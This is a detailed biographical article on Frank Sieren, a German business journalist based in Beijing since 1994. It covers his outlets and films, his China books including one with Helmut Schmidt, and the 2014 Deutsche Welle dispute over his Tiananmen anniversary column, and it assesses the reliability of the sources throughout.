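# Frank Sieren: German journalist in Beijing and author of books on China

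## Who is Frank Sieren, and how did a German reporter come to spend three decades in Beijing?

Frank Sieren (born 1967) is a German business journalist, author and documentary filmmaker who has lived in Beijing since August 1994. He has written about China for many of the big German newspapers and business magazines, made films for public television, and published several popular books, including one with former chancellor Helmut Schmidt. In 2014 a column he wrote about the Tiananmen massacre caused a dispute at Deutsche Welle (DW), Germany's publicly funded international broadcaster. In recent years he has written increasingly about Chinese technology, especially cars.

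Much of the biographical information about Sieren comes from publishers, speaker agencies and conference organisers, who have something to sell. They mostly agree on the basic facts, but they seem to copy from one another and are slow to update their profiles.

There is little other information about Sieren's life before China. According to London Speaker Bureau's *Frank Sieren*, an agency profile, he studied political science with a focus on economics, first at the University of Trier and then at the Otto Suhr Institute, the political science department of the Free University of Berlin. The agency and the bookseller jpc both give his year of birth as 1967. But in *China expert and premium speaker Frank Sieren*, an article for a rival agency published in the first days of January 2022, Katharina Schlangenotto calls him a 57-year-old from Saarbrücken, which would mean he was born in 1964.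 More sources support 1967, though the bookseller and the agency may well have taken it from the same blurb.

Sieren writes in the foreword to *Zukunft? China!* (2018) ("Future? China!") that he arrived in Beijing in August 1994 and found a country that the reformer Deng Xiaoping had already begun to open. If the birth year is right, he was 26 or 27.

Deng had toured the southern boom towns in early 1992 to restart market reforms, which had stalled after the army put down the Beijing protests of June 1989. Foreign companies followed, on Chinese terms. To build cars in China, a foreign carmaker needed a Chinese partner and could own at most half of the joint company. In *Der Auto-Schock* (2025) ("The Car Shock"), Sieren credits Karl Hahn, Volkswagen's chief executive in the 1980s, with making VW the first big foreign manufacturer to produce in China. The VW Santana became the first car of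 the new middle class, and in 2003 almost one in three cars in China was still a VW. German firms had the technology, and Chinese officials controlled access to the market. Their bargaining over the exchange gave a German business reporter in Beijing a subject that mattered at home.

By the time he arrived, Sieren recalls, his Cold War schooling had drummed into him that communism was far inferior to capitalism and that dictatorships don't last. He says he never believed China would collapse, but was much too cautious about how fast it would rise. He wrote this 24 years later, in a book that urges Germans to stop underrating China, so it is weaker evidence of his views at the time than something written in 1994 would be.

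Neither Sieren's publisher nor his agencies explain why he went to Beijing, but one agency, Premium Speakers, offers a talk by him on why a foreigner doesn't become Chinese even after 30 years. The agency's English text quotes him as saying that "my home has long been China. My home remains Germany." The German original presumably uses *Zuhause* (the place where one lives) for the first "home" and *Heimat* (the place one comes from) for the second. He adds that China is not a country of immigration, and that people there might laugh if he called himself a Chinese of German origin.

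### Correspondent, columnist, consultant

Penguin, Sieren's publisher, printed the fullest list of his outlets in *Der Auto-Schock*. Over the past quarter of a century, the publisher writes, he has worked as a correspondent for these:

- the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, a national daily from Munich
- *WirtschaftsWoche*, a weekly business magazine
- *Die Zeit*, a national weekly newspaper from Hamburg
- *Handelsblatt*, a business daily
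- the *Tagesspiegel*, a Berlin daily
- Deutsche Welle
- China.Table, a professional newsletter on China from the publisher Table.Media

The outlets listed for Sieren "now also" include The Pioneer, the journalist Gabor Steingart's media company. London Speaker Bureau adds the news magazine *Der Spiegel*. The bookseller jpc's note on *China to go* instead lists *WirtschaftsWoche*, the business magazine *Capital*, and *Vanity Fair*.

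The word "correspondent" covers rather different jobs. A staff correspondent is employed by one outlet, which pays the salary and usually the office costs, expects coverage of whatever happens, and has a say in what other paid work the correspondent does. A freelance correspondent sells articles to several outlets, sometimes with a monthly retainer from one of them, and can write books, make films or give paid talks without asking permission. A columnist, who may or may not be on staff, writes signed, first-person opinion pieces in a regular slot. German editors use *Korrespondent* for both staff and freelance correspondents. China's rules tie a resident foreign journalist's press card to a particular news organisation, so someone who earns a living from several outlets must still be formally attached to one of them.

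Where dates are available, Sieren's career looks more like that of a freelancer with columns. When Deutsche Welle announced a television show he was about to host, in *Reporting on Asia from Beijing with 'Asia Talk'* (December 2009), it said he was reporting on Asia for "a prominent German newspaper", which it did not name. A Deutsche Welle profile from around 2013, judging by the latest book it mentions, called him "Senior Asia Columnist for Handelsblatt" and said he also reported for *Die Zeit*. He was not the only journalist covering Beijing for *Die Zeit*, since Georg Blume, who also worked for the Berlin daily *taz*, had been a correspondent there since 1997. By 2018 Penguin was describing Sieren's work for *WirtschaftsWoche* and *Die Zeit* in the past tense ("for a long time") and calling him the China expert of *Handelsblatt*. His publisher and agents give no years for his work for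 the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* and the *Tagesspiegel*. Penguin's list of outlets may be chronological, with the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* first and The Pioneer last, but Penguin doesn't claim that it is.

The China.Table years are the easiest to date because the articles are online. One of the earliest, from February 2021, is Sieren's account of what Chinese experts and business people expected of Joe Biden, who had been president for just under four weeks. In spring 2023 Sieren was still writing for China.Table, covering an Australian study that put China ahead of the EU countries in 37 of 44 important technologies. Much of the work is about cars, robotaxis and space, but Sieren also interviewed the China head of the football club Borussia Dortmund and reported on the discovery of 9,000-year-old beer residues in southern China. Many of the pieces ran in both German and English.

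In 2014 the *New York Times* called Sieren a "media consultant", which differs from the other labels because advising clients isn't journalism. It may still be accurate, since a freelance can do both. Salzburg Summit's *Frank Sieren*, a conference profile, calls him a keynote speaker and "China coach" as well as a correspondent. The label matters to readers mainly because of what it suggests about his income. A staff correspondent depends on one employer, while someone with Sieren's mix of work also depends on book sales, lecture fees and perhaps clients. All of these benefit if China seems important and hard to understand without a guide, though that isn't evidence that any particular article is slanted.

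### Films and television

From 2007 Sieren also made documentaries for the German public broadcasters ZDF (the second national channel) and ARD (a network of regional broadcasters that includes SWR in the south-west). Premium Speakers lists five of these documentaries.

| Film | Broadcaster | Date | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Und ewig lockt das Öl – Chinas Griff nach Afrika* ("The eternal lure of oil: China's grab for Africa") | ZDF | 2007 | China in Africa |
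| *Peking Opera on the Persian Carpet* | ZDF | autumn 2008 | relations between China and Iran |
| *Chinese in Porsche Fever* | SWR | summer 2009 | newly successful Chinese on a trip through the Black Forest |
| *Nähen bis zum Umfallen?* ("Sewing until you drop?") | ZDF | probably 2010 | German inspectors in Asian factories |
| *Im Steppenwind* ("In the steppe wind") | ARD | February 2012 | an ultralight pilot who photographs the changes in Inner Mongolia from the air |

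The factory film has the best independent support. A film database lists Sieren as the director of *Inside Asian Sweatshops*, which German Documentaries dates to 2010. The film follows Maren Boehm and Charles Dickinson as they check garment factories in Bangladesh, India and southern China for two Western retailers. Some are model factories and others are appalling, and managers save money at the expense of workers' safety. Sieren's crew also visited workers at home and talked to trade unionists. This is very likely *Nähen bis zum Umfallen?* under its export title, because the subjects match so closely. The film's contact address belongs to Sino Communications, a Beijing company, rather than to ZDF, which again fits with Sieren working outside the broadcasters.

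ZDF showed Sieren's 45-minute Africa film for the 2007 G8 summit, with a market share of over 10 percent according to the agency London Speaker Bureau. The agency also credits him with "the first documentary ever on China's involvement in Africa", presumably meaning this film, but it offers no support for the claim and nobody else has confirmed it. Britain's Channel 4 had a film on the same subject in the 2007 series of *Unreported World*, according to a programme description that a blog reprinted as *China's African takeover* (2012). In it the reporter Aidan Hartley and the producer Tom Porter travel to Zambia, where Chinese companies were buying up copper and cobalt. Some Zambians tell Hartley about new jobs and skills, and others complain that the Chinese care only about money. It isn't clear which film came first, but Sieren was certainly early and may have been first on German television.

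*Asia Talk*, the show Deutsche Welle announced in 2009, was a weekly half-hour in English and German. DW planned eight episodes and recorded the show in a 1950s Bauhaus-style factory in Beijing's Dashanzi art district. In the first episode, broadcast on 3 December 2009, the former chancellor Gerhard Schröder discussed the conflict between business interests and human rights. The German ambassador to China, Michael Schaefer, was a guest in January. Constanze Tress introduced his episode for DW in *Asia Talk # Partners! But how?* (2010) by remarking that Western countries like to point fingers at China but will have to find a way to get along with it. Sieren and the broadcaster had therefore known each other for at least four years by the time of the 2014 dispute.

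According to London Speaker Bureau, he also co-founded and moderates the Media Forum China, an annual meeting of German and Chinese journalists that the Bosch Stiftung, a large German foundation, has run since 2010. American journalists joined in 2017.

### Reliability of the biographical sources

A common claim about Sieren is that no Western business journalist has lived in China longer. Penguin printed it in 2018 and again in 2025. London Speaker Bureau, Schlangenotto and the Salzburg Summit repeat it, and Frankfurter Buchmesse's *Frank Sieren* says "much longer than any other". The five sources probably all repeat one original statement, so they shouldn't count as five confirmations, and none of them compares his time in China with that of a specific journalist.

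The claim depends heavily on the word "business". Andreas Landwehr became Beijing bureau chief of the German news agency dpa in 1993, a year before Sieren arrived. Landwehr covered general news, so his earlier start doesn't refute the claim as worded, but it would seriously weaken the claim without that word. Sieren's long residence in Beijing is not in doubt. In 2009 Deutsche Welle wrote that he had lived there for more than 15 years, which fits an August 1994 arrival to within a few months. The agencies' other superlative, that he has written more books on China than any other German journalist, is also weak because nobody has published a count.

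Sieren's promoters like to cite praise from *The Times* of London, but the wording varies. Deutsche Welle says the paper called him one of "Germany's definitive experts on China", while Premium Speakers quotes it as "authoritative China expert in Germany". It looks as if somebody translated an English phrase into German and somebody else translated it back.

Outdated text is the more common problem. Premium Speakers says he has lived in China for "a decade and a half", then advertises the talk about his 30 years there. In its German profile, London Speaker Bureau includes a book from October 2023 but still says he has spent "almost a quarter of a century" in the country, which was right in about 2018. It also still calls him a *Handelsblatt* columnist. The note that the bookseller jpc shows under a 2023 book is probably even older, because it lists *Vanity Fair* among his current outlets,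 and the magazine had a German edition only from 2007 to 2009. Deutsche Welle dates his bestseller *The China Code* to 2004, while London Speaker Bureau dates it to 2006.

This makes it hard to say whom he works for now. The Salzburg Summit presents him as China correspondent of *WirtschaftsWoche*. Penguin's 2025 note lists that magazine among his outlets of the past 25 years and says he "now also" works for The Pioneer. Penguin's note is probably the later of the two, because the Salzburg organisers credit him with 30 years in Beijing and name his 2023 book but not *Der Auto-Schock*. The Pioneer is therefore the best answer for 2025, though he may have had other clients too. The headline of *Man kann beobachten, wie die Marke Porsche in China regelrecht verglüht* (2026), an October interview in the Stuttgarter Zeitung about the German car industry, describes him only as a "China-Experte".

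## What did the early books argue, and what did Helmut Schmidt bring to them?

Sieren's first big success was *Der China Code*, a book about how the booming "Middle Kingdom" was changing Germany. Econ published it in February 2005, according to the author's note to Sieren's *Regime de concubinato* (2006), an essay that covers the same ground. (The Konrad Adenauer Foundation, which is close to Germany's Christian Democrats, printed the essay in Portuguese. The German original had appeared in the journal *Internationale Politik* in December 2005.) The library record for Sieren's *The China code* (2007) also dates the German edition to 2005, so Deutsche Welle's date of 2004 is wrong. London Speaker Bureau's 2006 may really belong to the English edition. Palgrave Macmillan put Sieren's *The China Code* (2007) on sale in October 2006 with the following year on the imprint, and gave it a gloomier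 subtitle, *What's Left for Us?*

Both author's notes describe Sieren as the head of *WirtschaftsWoche*'s China office, so in these years he was probably much closer to a staff correspondent than he was later.

### How China used other people's rules

Sieren wants to explain how a poor communist country got ahead in a world economy whose rules Western countries had written. He begins by arguing that Western and Japanese companies need new customers, and that the number of customers with money to spend is growing faster in China than anywhere else. Because no other country can offer such a market, the Chinese government can demand technology in return for access to it.

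Foreign companies then build factories in China that produce for export. By Sieren's figures, foreigners had invested more than 530 billion dollars since the late 1970s, and Chinese exports reached about 600 billion dollars in 2004, up 35 percent in a year. The surplus adds to China's foreign currency reserves, which stood at more than 710 billion dollars when he wrote the essay. He argues that China can now move the dollar and the euro by shifting these reserves, and can afford to bid up the price of raw materials. Its power over the dollar is limited, though, because a central bank that dumps dollars also cuts the value of the dollars it still holds.

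Meanwhile the government kept foreign speculators out. The yuan was not freely tradable, and foreigners had little access to Chinese stock exchanges and banks. Sieren thinks this is why the Asian financial crisis of the late 1990s and the stock market crash a few years later did China so little harm.

The best detail is in the chapter on the World Trade Organization (WTO), Sieren's *The Globalisation Trap* (2007). China joined in December 2001 after nearly fifteen years of negotiations, and German companies expected an open market. What they got, at least in the car trade, was this:

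- The WTO obliged China to issue a certain number of import licences a year, but didn't fix when or to whom. In theory officials could give all of them to one manufacturer on the last day of December.
- Dealers could not sell imported cars alongside Chinese-made ones, so foreign manufacturers had to build a second sales network.
- German luxury cars that already met the strict Euro 4 exhaust standard had to pass a test for the much laxer Euro 1, plus a 50,000-kilometre endurance run.

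Companies that wanted to supply power stations or underground railways had to bring in local manufacturers, and some tenders explicitly required them to hand over technology. If a German firm refused, a French, American or Australian one would accept.

Sieren points out that Western countries have also protected their own industries. George W. Bush protected American steel with tariffs that the WTO condemned, and Germany had subsidised its shipbuilders for years. Sieren partly admires the Chinese strategy. He argues that China puts its own social stability before free trade and draws capital from rich countries to a poor one, which is what anti-globalisation protesters had been asking for.

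The chapter is not fully reliable as a source. Sieren writes that some American troops started the 2001 invasion of Afghanistan from Mongolia, which is false. He also lists Kurdistan among the founders of a regional security alliance with China and Russia, when he must mean Kyrgyzstan. The translation is rough throughout, so some of the mistakes may not be his.

### The concubine economy

Sieren calls this way of handling foreign companies the "concubine economy". He writes in the essay that China's planners oblige competing foreign companies to form joint ventures with a Chinese parent group. The companies must then vie for the parent's attention, as concubines once did for the emperor's. In the English edition, Sieren's chapter *The Concubine Economy* (2007) applies the image to Volkswagen, General Motors and Toyota. Shanghai's state-owned carmaker SAIC, for instance, had joint ventures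 with both Volkswagen and General Motors. Each had to worry that SAIC would favour the other, and so had a reason to hand over newer technology than it wanted to.

Banking worked in a similar way. Chinese regulators made it expensive for foreign banks to open branches and left them with thin margins on loans, so buying a minority stake in a Chinese bank was a more attractive way to enter the market. In August 2004 the British bank HSBC paid 1.75 billion dollars for 19.9 percent of the Bank of Communications, China's fifth largest bank. According to Sieren, HSBC got no say in decisions but now had an interest in teaching its partner the business, and its name made the Chinese bank more attractive to other investors. He argues that the system worked brilliantly for China because Western banks competed so fiercely with one another. Even so, he thinks the deal was one of the best a foreign bank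 could get in those difficult times.

His longest example is the aircraft maker Fairchild Dornier, from Oberpfaffenhofen near Munich. The company had delivered 19 small regional jets to China and had a firm order for 21 more. Then China did not issue import licences for the finished planes. Zeng Peiyan, who ran the state planning commission, told the Germans that they could deliver more only if they shared their technology and developed a new regional jet with the Chinese aircraft industry. Fairchild Dornier gave in and negotiated, while the unpaid planes stood in its yard and the cost of developing another model used up its money. The Chinese side broke off the talks a week before the German chancellor's visit in November 2001. About five months later the company was insolvent.

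Sieren calls this a coldly calculated move to get the technology cheaply. He may be right about the motive, but he names no source for it, and by his own account the plan failed. The state aircraft industry decided that the plane would be too expensive and perhaps too complicated to build alone. D'Long, a Shanghai conglomerate with no experience of aircraft, took over the most interesting parts of the company and then stopped paying. China didn't get the plane and built others with Embraer of Brazil instead. The case is good evidence that Chinese officials could make a German aircraft maker wait until it failed, but rather poor evidence that this brought them technology.

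The image of the concubine also overlooks that Volkswagen, unlike an emperor's concubine, could leave. It chose to stay and for many years did very well out of it. The image suits companies that had already sunk money into China better than those still deciding whether to go.

Sieren later devoted a book to the idea, *Die Konkubinenwirtschaft*, about why Western companies fail in China. In Cheshmandaz's *Now Reading* (2011), a blogger who was reading the book liked its case studies of German businessmen who had failed or succeeded there.

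### Germany as an open-air museum

Sieren argues that as companies move production to Asia, Germany loses jobs and tax revenue just as more unemployed people need welfare. He adds that the Chinese leadership can't be expected to worry about five million unemployed Germans when, by his figure, China has 200 million unemployed of its own. He concedes that the world economy is not a zero-sum game, but writes in the same sentence that China's rise will irrevocably mean the decline of the West.

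Sieren seems to confuse relative with absolute decline here. If China grows faster than Germany, Germany's share of the world economy shrinks, but Germans can still get richer, partly by selling machines to China. Speckmann (2015), in *Pazifisch planen*, a review of four books on the new world order, reports this objection from the Viennese journalist Thomas Seifert, who argued that China's success need not come at Europe's expense and counted Germany among the countries with a current account surplus with China. Sieren's case is stronger for particular industries and towns than for Germany as a whole.

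The essay ends with a satirical picture of Germany in 2050, when the country lives off Asian tourists who come for clean rivers, old buildings and intact forests. Former car workers earn their living in replicas of twentieth-century streets at Volkswagen's theme park in Wolfsburg, and officials protect Lübeck's old town and the Nuremberg Christmas market from any change. Sieren's serious point is that Germans must learn to succeed under rules that others set, and that this will take more than one generation.

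He also has to explain why China won't stall as Japan did after 1989. Japan, he argues, tried to develop everything itself behind closed markets, while China uses the strength of foreign companies, much as a martial artist uses an opponent's. That difference is real, but he then estimates how long China's growth will last from population and speed of development alone. Japan, with 126 million people, needed about 30 years to reach one of the world's highest living standards. China has about ten times as many people and, with foreign know-how, should develop twice as fast, so he concludes that it can expect five times 30, or 150, years of high growth.

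This makes no sense, because a larger population means more workers as well as more people to make rich. How long a poor country can grow quickly depends mostly on how far its output per person lags behind that of the leading economies. By Sieren's method, Singapore, with roughly four million people, should have needed one year at Japan's pace.

He acknowledges the repression in the essay, writing that the struggle over scarce resources regularly violates human rights, that the rural population suffers most, and that the state still persecutes dissidents. But he gives the topic little space, and his figure of 600 coal mine deaths in the previous year is far too low. The official Chinese count for 2004 was about 6,000, so the Portuguese translation may have dropped a zero.

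According to Deutsche Welle's profile, *Der China Code* topped the economics bestseller list for months. The publisher supplied the press praise in the bookseller's entry for Sieren's *The China Code*, so it doesn't show how the book was received overall. But even this praise includes the *Financial Times Deutschland*'s description of his theories as "original and controversial".

### Nachbar China

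Helmut Schmidt, the Social Democrat who governed West Germany from 1974 to 1982, was 87 when he and Sieren published *Nachbar China* ("Neighbour China") in autumn 2006. The book is a conversation, which makes it very different from *Der China Code*. In the 325-page paperback (2007), Schmidt answers Sieren's questions about Chinese history, politics and business, starting with his first trip in 1975 and his meetings with Mao Zedong and Deng Xiaoping. Schmidt was one of the few Germans who could describe how Chinese leaders talked in private, though readers have to take his memory of those talks largely on trust.

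Schmidt covered much of the same ground in an interview that month, DW's *China is Going to Overtake Germany In the Next Few Years* (2006). He had arrived in Beijing at the end of October 1975, the first German chancellor to visit. Zhou Enlai, the Chinese premier, had invited him but was already ill, so Mao received him instead. Schmidt recalled that Mao had had a stroke and spoke so indistinctly that three interpreters sometimes had to confer, write down what they thought he had said and show it to him for approval.

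Deng did most of the talking, for several hours over several days. The two sides disagreed on some points, particularly détente with the Soviet Union. Schmidt thought his later conversations with Deng, in the 1980s, mattered more. He credited Deng with an extraordinary grasp of economics and with most of China's upswing.

He told DW that Mao had done a great deal to free China from Japan but had then made three major mistakes: the Great Leap Forward (in which millions starved), the Hundred Flowers campaign and the Cultural Revolution. In Sieren's obituary column for Schmidt, *Sieren's China* (2015), Schmidt describes Mao as charismatic and half-educated, and says "reason was not his forte."

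Schmidt was relaxed about China as a power. He argued that Germans who believed in competition had to accept new competitors, as they once had with Japan and South Korea, and that the West's unease about China had no moral justification. He wanted Germans to see good, neighbourly relations as in their own interest. He worried about capitalism in a country that was only beginning to build a welfare state, and hoped that a return to old Chinese ethical principles would restrain it. Sieren had presented many of the same facts as a sudden disruption of comfortable lives. Schmidt contributed the view that they were a fairly ordinary event in world history, though an unusually large one.

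Schmidt also predicted in September 2006 that China's economy would overtake Germany's within a few years and Japan's "probably within 15 to 20." It passed Germany's in 2007 and Japan's in 2010, so Schmidt, despite his great optimism about China, had been much too cautious about Japan. In 2014 the Chinese scholar Wang Hui told him that many economists expected China to be the largest economy by 2030. Schmidt replied, in HuffPost's *Japan Has No Friends in Asia. Neither does China* (2014), that it would happen, whether in 2030 or 2040. China's economy is not yet the largest at market exchange rates, but adjusted for the country's lower prices, it became the largest around the time he spoke.

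Schmidt's refusal to criticise China is the contested part of his view. When DW's interviewer, Zhu Hong, asked about one-party rule, Schmidt answered that China had never had an opposition party in 3,000 years, and that foreigners had no business telling it what was best. He said the death penalty there was none of his business either. He also thought China's foreign policy had been very cautious.

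The historical claims are weak. Several parties competed in China's parliamentary elections of 1912–13, and the Communists were once an opposition party. China also fired missiles into the waters around Taiwan in 1995 and 1996, actions that are hard to describe as cautious.

The Society for Threatened Peoples, a German human rights group, had a better objection than the historical one. In its *STP criticizes the former chancellor* (2013), Asia specialist Ulrich Delius replied to Schmidt's remarks on a television talk show. Delius said that nobody had forced the Chinese government to sign human rights agreements, but it had chosen to sign the convention against torture. Asking it to comply was therefore a matter of international law, he argued, and did not impose Western values. This challenges the core of Schmidt's position, that each country settles rights for itself. Once a government has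 signed a treaty, the other countries that signed it have a legitimate interest in whether it complies.

In the obituary column, Sieren asks whether Schmidt ignored the system's victims. Schmidt's answer was that he would go to the barricades for human rights in his own country, but had no right to publicly advise people in other countries on how to attain them. Sieren doesn't challenge this answer or include a reply from a critic or a Chinese dissident. He also doesn't mention that he and Schmidt had written a book together.

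In this warm piece, Schmidt is still asking about the new China a few weeks before his death at 96. Sieren kept returning to him, using Schmidt's 1990 meeting with Deng in his DW columns and opening *Der Auto-Schock* with a Schmidt quotation.

### From business etiquette to Africa

Sieren's next book, *Business Know-how China* (2007), was more modest. It is a guide for German business travellers, with chapters on the country and on dealing with Chinese partners, a guide to three cities and a short language section. An academic reviewer liked the background chapters, especially the one on the economy, but little else. Sieren sorts Chinese businessmen by their clothes into a "peasant type", a "Louis Vuitton-Prada-Boss type" and the "international businessman", and the reviewer thought this reflected German ideas of China more than the Chinese themselves. Sieren also dismisses the fear of losing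 face as a myth, although research on German–Chinese encounters contradicts him. The book gives no advice on working with interpreters, on whom most of its readers would depend, and has no Chinese characters for travellers to show taxi drivers. These are serious faults in a practical book, especially from an author who had by then spent 13 years in Beijing.

After that the titles became more alarming again. The subtitle of *Der China-Schock* (2008) is about how Beijing bends the world to its will. *Angst vor China* ("Fear of China", 2011) came out after the financial crisis had hurt the West far more than China, and its subtitle is about how the new world power is using "our crisis". Worldcrunch's *Deconstructing Western Fears of China* describes the book as plainly written, with a deliberately provocative title, and covering nuclear development, American manufacturing, oil, aircraft, Tibet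 and water pollution. Sieren's basic idea hadn't changed much since 2005. He still argued that Chinese leaders pursue a rational economic strategy and that the West's troubles give them room to do so.

In *Geldmacht China* (2013), Sieren applied his argument to money. According to the subtitle, the yuan's rise is weakening the euro and the dollar. Others had also expected the yuan to become important. The Globalist's *China Proud and Patient* contains a forecast of three great world currencies, the dollar, the euro and the yuan.

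So far it hasn't turned out that way. At the end of 2024, according to the International Monetary Fund, central banks held nearly 58 percent of their disclosed reserves in dollars, about 20 percent in euros and only about 2 percent in yuan. The yuan does better in trade with China, but it isn't close to rivalling either currency. Part of the explanation is in *Der China Code*. China could hardly have a world currency while keeping the controls that protect it from speculators, because those controls leave foreigners unsure of getting their money out again and so reluctant to keep their savings in yuan.

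Sieren had been interested in Africa since at least his 2007 television film, and in 2015 he published *Der Afrika-Boom* with his brother Andreas, who had lived in Botswana and South Africa for 15 years. They claim that ten years of Chinese, Indian and Brazilian investment had helped Africa more than 50 years of Western aid. They note that sub-Saharan Africa's economy had grown by more than 5 percent a year for a decade. They predict that the continent will replace Asia as the factory of the world within two decades if Africans can create enough jobs and build enough power stations and other infrastructure.

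Speckmann, who headed the German finance ministry's speechwriting unit but was giving a personal opinion, found the book full of facts and sharply argued. He thought the brothers were enthusiastic but not naive, since they also describe Chinese companies that cheat Africans, and protests over wages and working conditions.

Speckmann was perhaps too kind about the comparison with aid. The growth coincided with a boom in raw material prices, which would have helped African exporters no matter who had invested there. When those prices fell, the region's growth dropped to less than 2 percent in 2016. Some of the progress he lists, such as the halving of child mortality, also owes a good deal to vaccines and mosquito nets that Western donors helped pay for. The brothers' forecast runs until about 2035, so it could still come true.

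## Why did a 2014 column on Tiananmen cause a dispute at Deutsche Welle?

On 4 June 2014, the 25th anniversary of the Tiananmen massacre, Deutsche Welle (DW) published a column by Sieren about what the killings in Beijing had meant for East Germany. He argued that Western accounts exaggerated the events and that 1989 had remained an exception in Chinese history. Chinese exiles and human rights activists protested. DW then ran an exchange between Sieren and the exiled journalist Chang Ping, and in August it ended the contract of another critic, Su Yutong, who wrote for its Chinese service.

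In spring 1989 students and other citizens occupied Tiananmen Square in central Beijing for weeks. The government declared martial law on 20 May, and on the night of 3 June the army forced its way into the city with tanks and live ammunition. There is still no independent count of the dead. Fei's *“The Tiananmen Massacre” or “The Beijing June Fourth Massacre”?* gives the main estimates. The government admitted to more than 200 dead civilians, 36 of them students, while Amnesty International estimated in August 1989 that soldiers had killed at least 1,000 civilians in the week from 3 June. Much of the killing took place on the roads leading to the Square, so Fei objects to calling it simply a massacre of students inside the Square.

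### Schabowski's trip to Beijing

Sieren (2014), in *From Tiananmen to Leipzig*, tells the story through Günter Schabowski, a member of the Politburo, the small group that ran East Germany's ruling party (the SED). About a month after the massacre, the party leader, Erich Honecker, sent Schabowski to Beijing to congratulate the Chinese on crushing a counter-revolution. Schabowski was also supposed to find out what had really happened, because the Politburo didn't trust Western media.

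Jiang Zemin, the new head of the Chinese Communist Party, told Schabowski that soldiers had cleared the Square peacefully and that things had got out of hand only in the neighbouring streets, where about 400 people died. Schabowski later recalled this as "a surprising confession of weakness". By his account, Jiang spoke of the protesters as confused students, not as counter-revolutionaries, and was so shaken that Schabowski decided not to pass on Honecker's congratulations.

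Sieren thinks Jiang's tone affected events in Germany. A few months later, the East German leaders had to decide whether to use force against demonstrators in Leipzig. Schabowski says that he and Egon Krenz, who was about to replace Honecker, had learned from Beijing that they must not do so. Sieren also cites Helmut Schmidt, who met Deng Xiaoping in 1990 and got the impression that Deng didn't want to repeat the crackdown.

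Sieren relies here on what Schabowski remembered long afterwards, but Schabowski's telegram to Honecker at the time was very different. In *Letter to Cde. Erich Honecker from Cde. Schabowski*, Schabowski (1989) reports that he did convey "heartfelt greetings and congratulations". He writes that Jiang described a "counterrevolutionary revolt" with deep roots and blamed the United States and his own predecessor, Zhao Ziyang. Jiang also dismissed the "bloodbath" as a lie that Western media kept repeating, and claimed that the troops had fired only at the last moment, in self-defence. Schabowski doesn't mention 400 dead, or any sign that Jiang was shaken.

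The telegram may be slanted too. Schabowski was writing to a hardliner who had told him to deliver congratulations, so he had reason to say he had done so and to leave out anything that made Jiang look soft. Some details fit the later story, since Jiang spoke of the students' "confusion" and admitted that the party had been divided. But after East Germany collapsed, Schabowski had just as good a reason to remember himself as a doubter. The telegram was written within about a day, so it is probably the better evidence of what Jiang said.

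The Chinese leaders didn't sound subdued in public. *DDR-Delegation in China voller "Dankbarkeit" empfangen* (1989), an article in the journal *China aktuell*, reports that when Krenz visited Beijing in late September, Jiang thanked the East Germans for being the first in the world to support the suppression of the "counter-revolutionary putsch". The same issue reports that the big Chinese newspapers had printed calligraphy by Deng praising the martial-law troops as defenders of the nation.

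The link to Leipzig is weaker still. Maubach recounts in *Unwahrscheinliches Glück* ("Improbable luck") that Honecker demanded in late September that the security forces suppress the protests at the outset, and that a plan for Leipzig provided for the use of force. On 9 October about 70,000 people marched anyway. Officials in Leipzig held their forces back, and Krenz approved this by telephone only when the march was nearly over. The massacre quite possibly made East German leaders more hesitant, because they had seen how it damaged China's standing abroad. But only Schabowski's memory supports the idea that Jiang's tone of voice made the difference.

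A minor part of the column is better supported. Sieren writes that President George H. W. Bush quietly sent his adviser Brent Scowcroft to Beijing to say that Washington would show outrage in public and repair relations behind the scenes. ChinaFile's *U.S.-China Diplomacy After Tiananmen* includes a record of Scowcroft's conversation with Deng on 2 July 1989, which confirms that the mission took place.

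### The plea for fairness

Sieren opens the column by saying that we will probably never know what really happened, and ends it with a plea for fairness. He calls Western exaggeration "just as shameful as the silence" that the Chinese government imposes. He argues that both hinder agreement on matters such as how wrong it is to jail people who want to discuss 1989. If the West stopped exaggerating, he says, Chinese security officials could no longer claim that they had to protect citizens from being stirred up by the West. He adds that Western law distinguishes negligence from intent and a single killer from a serial killer, and that it has no guilt by association.

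Sieren put two faults on the same level, not two accounts of the massacre, and he clearly condemned jailing people for talking about it. The correspondent Ian Johnson was therefore not quite right when he summarised the column, in *The New York Times*' *German Broadcaster Fires Chinese Blogger* (August 2014), as claiming that the critics' view and the government's were equally valid.

The comparison is still bad. A newspaper that gets a death toll wrong can print a correction, and its readers can buy another newspaper, whereas the Chinese government locks people up. Martin-Liao (2014) writes in *Remembrance is Not Only a Right; It’s a Duty* that, on the day the column appeared, police stopped the Tiananmen Mothers, a group of bereaved relatives, from laying flowers where their sons and husbands had died. More careful Western headlines are unlikely to have changed that.

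### "One-off", "slip" or "passing lapse"?

The sentence that caused the most anger comes right after the passage on Schmidt and Deng. China Change, a website on human rights in China, translated it into English as "1989 has remained a one-off in the history of the New China." (New China is the People's Republic, founded in 1949.) Tienchi Martin-Liao, president of the Independent Chinese PEN Center, a writers' association, used "slip" instead of "one-off". Chang, quoting DW's Chinese version, used "passing lapse", and Chang's Chinese headline has *yishi shizu*, which means losing one's footing for a moment.

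The choice of word matters because "slip" suggests that the act wasn't quite intended, while "one-off" means only that it happened once. The English-language accounts don't give the German word, which was probably *Ausrutscher*, a slip that is out of character. That would explain all three translations, but this is a guess.

It is also unclear how long the sentence stayed in the German version. Chang (2014), in *Tiananmen Massacre not a “Passing Lapse” of the Chinese Government*, says that it disappeared from that version but remained in the Chinese one. Yet China Change's translation from the German still included the sentence in September. The translator may have worked from an early copy, DW may have restored the sentence, or Chang may have been mistaken. If someone did cut it, Sieren still stood by the claim, repeating it in his next article and calling it incontrovertible.

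The claim is defensible if it means only that the crackdown wasn't repeated. Sieren had just written that Deng didn't seem to want a repetition, and there was no later crackdown on that scale in Beijing. But the claim is plainly wrong about the whole history of the People's Republic, since the party's earlier campaigns had killed far more people. The word "slip" also understates the leadership's guilt, because it prepared the operation for two weeks under martial law.

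### Chang Ping's objections

Chang had been news director of *Southern Weekend*, one of China's boldest newspapers, until he lost the post over an article about Tibet. His writing was then banned across China, and he was living in Germany when DW invited him to reply.

Chang's main objection is that people know very well what happened in 1989. The party has never denied sending in the army. The world's media and the party's own *People's Daily* reported on it, Chinese leaders wrote about it in their memoirs, and many witnesses are still alive, including student leaders and the Tiananmen Mothers. If Western reporters got things wrong, Chang argues, it was mostly because the Chinese government obstructed, threatened and sometimes beat them. He thinks those who gave the orders benefit from the idea that nobody can ever know the truth.

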